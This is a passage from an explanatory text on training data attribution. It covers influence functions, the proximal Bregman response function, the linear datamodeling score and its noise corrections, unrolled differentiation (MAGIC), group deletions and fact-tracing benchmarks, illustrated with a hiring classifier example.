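| Proximity gap | Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters | 0.39 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | An objective that the trained parameters already minimise replaces the training loss | 0.41 | 61.7 |
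| Linearization error | A straight-line approximation replaces the exact solution | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | LiSSA's approximate calculation replaces an exact one | 0.01 | 3.3 |

The warm-start gap arises because a network can have many minima. Retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum from the original model's, whereas the influence formula only describes small changes to the model's current parameters.

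The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving the parameters. More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens this gap. The damping strength λ can also distort comparisons between methods. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than another solver, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping strengths for the two.

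To see the non-convergence gap, suppose that training in the earlier example had stopped at 3, before reaching the mean of 4. If someone deletes the 10 and finishes training, the parameter moves from 3 to 2, an apparent effect of −1. But finishing training on all four numbers would have moved it to 4, so the actual effect of the deletion is −2. Comparing the retrained model with the unfinished one mixes the effect of the deletion with that of longer training.

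Bae and colleagues combine the changes behind these three gaps in a new reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the parameters that minimise

average of D(θ, θₛ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new predictions on a training example have moved from the trained model's predictions. For common losses, minimising it amounts to training the network on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping. When ε is zero, the trained parameters already minimise the whole expression. When ε is −1/n, the expression rewards a higher loss on z but discourages other changes. The PBRF is therefore closer to making a finished model forget one example than to training a model that never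 saw it.

Practical influence estimates match the PBRF much better than they match retraining. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with the changes from retraining from scratch, 0.22 with those from retraining from the trained parameters and 0.98 with those from the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81, in the same order. Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so the exact values are uncertain, but the correlation with the PBRF was above 0.8 in all five networks they compared this way. Rankings agreed less consistently, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 in one network.

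An appendix to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* tests a simpler correction for unfinished training. The correction is to continue training twice from the same parameters, once with the example and once without, and take the difference. For the digits network, this raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.73, which suggests that much of the apparent failure came from comparing against a model that had trained for less time.

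The decomposition also clarifies the fragility debate. Stronger weight decay reduced the total discrepancy, as Basu and colleagues had found, but network depth did not strongly affect its components. Deleting a large share of the data sharply increased the linearization error, so a good match for single deletions doesn't guarantee one for groups of examples.

Researchers have since used the PBRF to check approximations that require less computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice. Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to compare methods on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster over several queries, and both were more accurate than gradient similarity. The training passages that EK-FAC ranked highest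 shared words with the query, while those that gradient similarity ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to it.

### Whether the new reference is useful

When influence estimates agree with the PBRF, the software has carried out the approximation well, but deleting the data before training might still not change the model's behaviour as predicted. Bae and colleagues' estimates look accurate partly because they compared them with the PBRF instead of with the effect of retraining, so how useful their result is depends on whether anyone needs to know the PBRF.

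The PBRF is useful for finding bad data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a training set of handwritten digits, then scored each image by how much removing it would change the model's loss on that image. Checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions gave similar results, and both methods did better than inspecting images at random. An engineer could use the same method to find past applications with mistaken verdicts, and could confirm each mistake by reading the application.

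Schioppa and colleagues identify another use for influence functions, based on how long their predictions stay accurate. They slightly reduced the weight of one training example and continued training from a saved model, using the same batches as in a run without the change. For the language model BERT, after a few steps, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes soon fell to around zero. For an image classifier, the correlation was lower from the start and also declined. The parameters of the two runs drifted apart roughly exponentially, even though they had removed the usual sources of randomness.

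They conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of fine-tuning (a short period of further training) but not those of retraining from scratch. They then used influence functions to correct mistakes. For each wrong answer, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong answer. With the image classifier, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

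Neither use requires an accurate forecast of what a model trained on different data would do, but explaining where a behaviour came from often does. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large changes in how a network is organised during training, because the PBRF describes only small changes to the finished model. The employer might want to know whether the marketing applicant would have passed if the company had never collected certain applications. The employer can use high influence scores to choose which applications to test, but someone still has to retrain the classifier without them.

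## Testing influence scores by retraining

Retraining is the most direct test of an influence score, but changing the random seed can alter the marketing applicant's score far more than removing one past application from the training data does.

### Deleting one example at a time

Suppose training on one past application raises the applicant's score by 0.001 on average, and the score's standard deviation across seeds is 0.05. The difference between one run with the application and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seventy times the effect. To reduce the standard error to half the effect, the engineer would have to average 20,000 runs of each kind.

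Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They argue that a low correlation between influence estimates and single retrainings does not necessarily mean the estimates are bad, because even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with such noisy results. They also report that common attribution methods approximate the spread of outputs after a deletion well. But when one deletion barely changes the spread, predicting no change would also come close. Noise is only part of the problem, because influence formulas describe small changes to a finished model rather than training from scratch.

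Using the same seed for the runs with and without an example gives them the same starting parameters and batches. This cancels much of the random variation, at least while the two runs stay close together. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used this design to test their influence method, which compresses stored gradients to handle large training sets. They chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and once without each chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. Deleting a passage shortened its batch from eight passages to seven and left every other batch unchanged.

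They averaged each passage's effect over the seeds, then compared the order of the 50 effects with the order of the influence scores. The average rank correlation over 487 queries was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The scores therefore help predict the effects of single deletions, but they often put passages in the wrong order. The test also used a very small training set, in which one passage matters more than it would among the 232,585 passages of the full collection.

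### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting many examples at once produces a larger effect, which is easier to tell apart from seed noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this idea. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as a standard metric for attribution methods. The procedure is:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Half of the data is a common choice.
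2. Train models on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average output for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains. A higher sum predicts a higher output.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

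Suppose an employer has only four past applications, A to D, with influence scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2 on the output "not recommended". There are six ways to keep two of them:

| Applications kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 4 |
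| B and D | −1 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 |
| C and D | −2 | 6 | 0.52 | 5 |

Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.89. Multiplying every influence score by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the LDS, unchanged. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method predicts the size of an effect. It also doesn't show that each example's score is right, since errors can cancel when the scores are added.

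### Correcting the score for noise

Seed noise makes the LDS too low. Vary and colleagues give a formula for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the noise ratio, which is the variance of the output between seeds divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. The true correlation is the one the tester would find by averaging over unlimited seeds. Seed noise increases the variance of the retrained outputs but is unrelated to the predictions, so it increases the denominator of the correlation without changing the numerator.

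The size of the problem depends on the task. Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even though each run left out a random half of the photographs, the seed affected the output more than the choice of photographs did. λ was 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on questions and answers. The seed probably matters less in fine-tuning because every run starts from the same pretrained model. The table shows the formula's results for a true correlation of 0.50.

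| Task | Noise ratio λ | Observed with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

So the same method could score 0.24 on one task and 0.46 on another, even if it is no less accurate on the first. Adding seeds helps, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Adding subsets doesn't help, because the formula holds for any number of them.

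Vary and colleagues instead estimate the variance caused by the seed and subtract it. In the CIFAR-10 task, the seed variance is 3.43 when the variance between subsets is scaled to 1. With two seeds per subset, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.7, which lowers a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.30. The differences between the two runs on each subset give an estimate of the seed variance. Subtracting half of that estimate from 2.7 leaves 1, and recalculating the correlation with this smaller variance gives 0.50 again. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, two seeds with the correction had much less bias than twenty seeds without it.

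Researchers may also want a score comparable with published results, most of which include some noise. They can estimate the conventional five-seed score from two seeds per subset by estimating the noise-free correlation and then adding back the effect of the noise that five seeds would leave. Vary and colleagues found that this method needed two to five times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy.

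The LDS uses ranks, so the corrected correlation is converted to a rank correlation. The conversion assumes that predictions and outputs together follow a bell-shaped distribution. This isn't exactly true, but across 220 settings the two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02.

A second correction is for the bias that comes from using few subsets. A rank correlation from a small sample is too close to zero on average, and averaging over thousands of queries doesn't fix this. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on CIFAR-10 as 96 without it. Four subsets were enough for a typical error of 3.2%, although this took 40 retrainings per subset.

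Influence scores are noisy too, because they depend on which trained model the software analyses. Averaging the scores from several models usually raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues could predict the result for a large group of models from as few as two. Comparing two attribution methods is therefore unfair if one averages over more models than the other.

Even with these savings, the LDS takes too much computation for the largest models. Li and colleagues replaced it with the tail-patch score, which measures whether one more training step on the highest-scoring examples makes the model more likely to produce the query's answer. On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher LDS generally had a higher tail-patch score. On OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, LoRIF scored 0.99, LoGRA 0.55 and a method that retrieves examples with similar activations 0.14. However, a separate language model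 used as a judge rated the examples retrieved by similarity as more relevant to the queries than LoGRA's. The tail-patch score is a better test of influence than apparent relevance, but it measures an example's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training.

### One training run or the average run

Averaging over seeds shows how models trained by the same procedure would turn out, on average, if certain examples were missing. But the marketing applicant was rejected by one particular classifier. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ask how that same classifier would have turned out if only its training data had been different. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the batches and every other source of chance, so the data alone determines the output. A method that predicts only from the data can't foresee the effect of an unknown seed, but when the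 seed is fixed, perfect prediction is possible in principle.

MAGIC uses unrolled differentiation, which treats the whole training run as one long formula and works out how the result would change with the weight of each example. In the earlier example of finding the mean of 0, 2, 4 and 10, suppose training starts at 0, moves a quarter of the way to the mean at each step, and stops after two steps. The parameter goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.75.

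At the first step, the 10 moves the parameter by 0.625. This is a quarter of its distance from the parameter, divided by four because it is one of four examples. At the second step, the pull of all four numbers shrinks that contribution to 0.469, and the 10 adds another 0.563, so its estimated total effect is about 1.03. Running the same two steps without the 10's pull gives 0.68 instead of 1.75, so the real effect is 1.07. The ordinary influence formula gives 2.06 because it assumes that training has finished.

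MAGIC does this calculation in reverse, starting from the query's output and going back through the training steps, adding up every example's contribution to each step. This gives the exact rate at which the output changes with each example's weight. The predicted effect of deleting an example is still a straight-line approximation, which is why the toy estimate was 1.03 instead of 1.07.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions with the LDS procedure, keeping the seed fixed and dropping a random 1% of the training data each time. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those from EK-FAC and TRAK, a method based on compressed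 gradients, were off by at least a factor of ten. The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage because they aim to predict the average run, not a run with a particular seed. MAGIC became less accurate when more data was dropped, as expected of a linear approximation.

The method only works if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights only slightly changes how sensitive the output is to those weights. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect on the output. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and adapting them can take work. A simple fix is to start the analysis from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. The method also requires replaying the original training run, so it can't be used on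 models whose training records are gone.

The other obstacle is computation. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is practical for one rejected applicant. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single query, and EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. For 500 applicants, however, MAGIC would need as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while the other two methods would need hardly more than they do for one.

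*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) combines queries so that large sets need fewer backward passes, but this loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. One backward pass can measure any weighted sum of queries, so the paper's method, SPELL, chooses informative sums and estimates the scores for each query from the results. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 when 1% of the data was dropped. Spending the 50 passes on 50 individual queries gave 0.22, and the full 500 passes gave 0.91. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, SPELL reached 0.39, compared with 0.995 for the full method.

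A second method in the same work, MAGE, is designed to recover the influence scores themselves. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its scores had a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but SPELL had the higher LDS, at 0.45 against 0.34. The LDS gives equal weight to every query, while the relative error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores. A method can therefore have a higher LDS but give much worse estimates of how large the influences are.

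Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training takes ever smaller steps and settles at a minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the ordinary influence formula, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. Because the theorem allows the loss to have many minima, it justifies influence functions better than the old assumption of a single minimum. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training. The theorem doesn't explain MAGIC's large advantage over EK-FAC, which could come from real training runs that stop too early for the theorem to apply, from EK-FAC's simplified curvature, or from both.

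Which question to ask depends on the decision. The fixed-run answer suits an applicant who wants to know why this classifier rejected her. But if the employer plans to delete some applications and retrain with a new seed, an effect that depends on the old batch order may not reappear. To predict the effect of the deletion, the employer could average MAGIC's predictions over many seeds, but this requires a separate calculation for each seed.

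### Effects that an average conceals

Averaging over seeds can also hide a change in how much the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the applicant's score for "not recommended" is 0.6 under every seed. After the employer deletes one old application, the score is 0.2 under half the seeds and 1.0 under the rest. The average is still 0.6, so by the usual measure the deleted application has no influence, even though the score now varies with the seed.

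Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which predicts how deleting training data changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They train several models with different seeds, then use unrolled differentiation or influence functions to estimate how the deletion would shift each model's output. The shifted outputs approximate the distribution after deletion. An engineer can compare it with the original by mean, variance, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

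These measures can select different examples. In an artificial task in which networks fitted a curve to points, deleting one point moved the average prediction most. Deleting its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain, and the Wasserstein distance ranked that neighbour first. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to find training images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

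The standard LDS compares averages, so a method could score well on it and still fail to identify the point that keeps predictions stable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest also calculating the LDS for the variance or the Wasserstein distance. Estimating a variance for each subset takes more seeds than estimating a mean, which would add to the already heavy computation the test requires.

### Deleting chosen groups

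The LDS uses random subsets, but people who act on influence scores delete particular groups, such as every application that one recruiter judged. Suppose ten nearly identical applications caused the classifier to reject marketers, and any one of them would have been enough. Deleting all ten would then have a large effect, even though deleting one would have none. A random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws. An LDS based on 300 subsets would probably include no such case, so it could be high even if the method failed on this group.

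*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested such groups in logistic regression. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature, some formed clusters, and others consisted of the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on a prediction. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and measured outputs.

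The predicted sizes were often wrong, mostly for the same reason as in the example of the mean: the formula still includes the deleted examples' curvature. An approximation that recalculated the curvature without the deleted group was accurate in most cases. The ranking can also fail, because the error varies between groups. The influence formula severely underestimates the effect of a group that supplied most of the curvature in some direction, but it may be nearly right for a group of the same size with many similar examples elsewhere in the data. Koh and colleagues constructed some datasets where these differences eliminated the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and others where a predicted effect had the wrong sign. The formula did much better on their real datasets, for reasons they could only partly explain.

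Li and colleagues provide some evidence on chosen groups for a neural network, GPT-2 small. For each of ten queries, they scored all 232,585 training passages, deleted the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones and retrained the model with three seeds. They then measured perplexity on the query, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Deleting the top 128 passages by LoRIF score, about 0.06% of the collection, raised perplexity by 0.87. Deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1, while deleting the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2. Deleting passages also reduced the number of training steps, but by the same amount for both quarters, so the gap between them comes from which passages were missing. The experiment didn't test whether the scores correctly predicted the size of each change.

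### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

Predicting the perplexity of a text is easier than changing how a model behaves. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to make four language models better or worse at abstaining, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score each fine-tuning example by its effect on 300 reference answers, most of them to questions with no known answer or with a false premise. One example with a high positive score paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal.

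The researchers selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores, which they call "helpful", and the 2.5% with the most negative scores, which they call "harmful". They then retrained each model after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses while leaving the questions unchanged. Some of the rewritten responses were abstentions and others were answers. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

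Deleting or doubling training examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and giving the examples other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting examples moved the models in the intended direction, and the effect was larger when the examples came from the influence ranking than when they were random.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows results for the "helpful" examples on two safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model. The unaltered model scored 0.841 on HarmBench and 0.792 on WJB-Harmful.

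| Change | Intended effect on safety | HarmBench: "helpful" | HarmBench: random | WJB-Harmful: "helpful" | WJB-Harmful: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Lower | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | Higher | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Higher | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Lower | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

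Deleting the "helpful" examples did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting their responses as compliance had a far larger effect. On WJB-Harmful, though, rewriting random examples the same way lowered the score almost as much, so most of the drop came from the new responses, not from which examples were selected. As a side effect, rewriting the responses as refusals lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

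Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when deletion has little effect. Their experiment supports this for abstention, but it isn't evidence that the influence scores are accurate. The scores apply to the original responses, and a rewritten response has a different gradient. The selected questions also tended to be ones nobody can answer, so new responses to them would probably affect abstention whether or not the original responses had.

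Deletion may have failed because EK-FAC's estimates were poor, because other examples taught the same behaviour, or because the scores correctly predicted small changes in the probability of the reference answers that didn't alter how often the models abstained. An employer who finds influential past applications could likewise correct the verdicts on them and get a better classifier, but the improvement wouldn't show that those applications had caused the marketing applicant's rejection.

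## Testing whether influential examples contain the relevant property

Retraining without the highest-scoring past applications would show whether they affected the marketing applicant's rejection, but not which of their features mattered. To find that out, researchers need a query that depends on one known property and a way to tell which training examples have it.

Language models suit this kind of test because a query can depend on a single fact or grammar rule. If a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", a reader would expect the most influential training sentences to state that fact, not just contain the word "Warsaw". But a high influence score doesn't guarantee this, because a sentence could affect the output without stating the fact.

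### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their test so that they would know which training sentences an answer depended on:

1. Train a full model on all the text and a filtered model on only the sentences without the property, with the same starting parameters.
2. Give both models a correct sentence and a wrong one that differ only in the property. Keep the pair as a query if the full model gives the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model does not.
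3. Calculate influence scores for the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences have the property. This share is the top-10 precision.

Step 2 matters because a model can often learn the same thing from other sentences. If the filtered model still gets a pair right, the removed sentences weren't necessary, so we have no reason to expect them at the top of the list.

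The researchers tested four grammatical properties and a set of facts. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and trained another model on Wikipedia for the facts. For each fact, they removed every sentence that named both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common.

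### The influence contrast

The sentence "The boy hurt himself" contains a reflexive pronoun, but it is also about a boy and an injury. A training sentence could have a high influence score because of any of these features. To isolate the pronoun, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract the score for the wrong sentence, "The boy hurt herself":

influence contrast of z = I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, wrong sentence)

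Here I(z, s) is the influence score of training sentence z for the query s. Suppose "The boy hurt the dog" scores 0.40 for the correct sentence and 0.39 for the wrong one, while "He blamed himself" scores 0.30 and 0.05. If we ranked by the score for the correct sentence alone, "The boy hurt the dog" would come first. Subtracting the score for the wrong sentence gives contrasts of 0.01 and 0.25, so "He blamed himself" comes first.

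Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for some properties but was much less precise for reflexives and words like "anymore". This limits how far the results apply in practice, since someone investigating an ordinary output usually has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract.

### What the top ten contained

The table gives the results for the models trained on the most text. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question. In the wh-island pairs, the question word must stay next to its noun.

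| Property | Correct and wrong sentence | Accuracy of full and filtered model | Only the full model right (queries kept) | Only the filtered model right | Best top-10 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
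| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 18.8%, 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | (same form) | 20.5%, 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar had the highest on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest, although its precision on wh-islands was 37%, compared with 15% for TrackStar. Even the 26% precision on Wikipedia facts is far above chance, because the sentences removed for all facts together made up 1.2% of the corpus.

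Some of the low scores may come from the test rather than the influence methods. On Wikipedia facts, the filtered model succeeded 158 times where the full model failed, compared with 261 losses. Lost knowledge can't explain those successes. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" helps the model with other capitals by eliminating a plausible wrong answer. Chance is another likely cause. They trained each model with only one seed, the two models saw the text in different orders, and a fact counted as lost if the filtered model missed it in any one of three wordings. Chance could also have produced some of the 261 losses. In those cases the removed sentences didn't decide the answer, so we shouldn't expect an accurate influence method to rank them highly.

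Sorting the sentences also introduced errors. In a sample checked by hand, only 62% of the sentences that the wh-island filter selected had the property, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The choice of queries also matters. When the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities for sentence length, the number of reflexive queries fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46%.

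Most of the grammatical misses were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to a correction that divides each score by the size of the training sentence's gradient, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

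The researchers counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both entities in the fact. But they had also removed many sentences that named only one, so some of the "misses" were among the sentences whose removal made the model forget the fact.

### Word matching as a baseline

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no information from the model, so an influence method should be able to beat it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, BM25 had 100% precision on reflexives and matched the best influence method on wh-islands, but did worse on everything else.

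BM25's 100% on reflexive pairs reflects how the test was built. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so BM25's contrast selects training sentences that contain "himself". The researchers had identified reflexive sentences by searching for the same pronouns, so every sentence containing one counted as a hit. With "I'm not playing anymore", both sentences in the pair contain "anymore" and differ only in "not", so BM25 searches for "not" instead of "anymore".

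Shared words could also explain many of the influence methods' hits. The query's pronoun appeared in 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved. The evidence for a more general connection is better for polarity items, because 17% of the hits contained a different polarity item from the query's. Kowal and colleagues try to reduce word matching by using a concept vector as the query.

### Tracing facts

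Fact tracing is the task of finding the training texts that state a fact the model has produced. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a benchmark for this task and found that every attribution method it tested did worse on real text than BM25, a search method based on word overlap. The gap was smaller on artificial text that expressed facts in varied wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that paraphrasing the queries sharply reduced BM25's accuracy, and that BM25 retrieved texts that shared the query's words but didn't agree with the fact.

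*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the influence method TrackStar and used it to search all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But in the tail-patch test, which trains the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

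Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction. But the tail-patch test uses the finished model, and a passage from which the model learned a fact early on may have little effect on it by then. The model also answered 1,592 of the 5,415 queries wrongly, so it may have had no knowledge to trace for many of them. Step 2 of Sindlinger and colleagues' design excludes such queries.

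TrackStar's advantage also disappeared when Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small GPT-2-style model they had trained on Wikipedia text (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*). One training step on BM25's ten best passages changed the probability of a generated sentence by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random passages. They counted increases and decreases alike and left out a correction that adapts TrackStar to the queries, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

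Chang and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to interpret a top-ranked passage that doesn't state the queried fact. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name, in which case the passage is a plausible source. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. That looks like an attribution error, but reading the passages isn't enough to tell whether either one influenced the model.

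### Misses caused by the method

Researchers can test whether attribution methods miss real sources by teaching a model facts it could not have learned elsewhere. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then varied one feature of the training data at a time. For a fact with n training documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top n.

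The recall of TRAK, the method based on compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, while EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers then added distractors, documents phrased like the query but about an unrelated function. These reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

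Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, so a few relevant tokens can get lost among many irrelevant ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

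where the negative log-odds is −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of the other. A token that states a well-learned fact therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's score.

Changing the loss to negative log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved recall. In one setting with distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing only the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The gradients contained the information needed to find the right documents, but the standard scores obscured it.

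Better recall alone doesn't show that the new scores measure influence more accurately. The factor 1 − p is part of the gradient the model trains on, so removing it changes what the score estimates. But retraining results support the change. Yu and colleagues used a procedure from *TRAK* (2023) that removes the highest-ranked documents from a set of real facts and retrains the model. With the new loss, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% with the old loss. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. This may be because the new loss raises the scores of documents that mattered earlier in training, before the model had learned the fact.

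### Learning from indirect evidence

A method can also miss the expected examples because the model learned from different ones. Linguists call a sentence indirect evidence for a grammar rule if it helps a learner infer the rule without containing the construction the rule governs. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed various constructions from the training text and found that models could still handle them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026) found no consistent effect from removing direct evidence. But models don't always learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), in which models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

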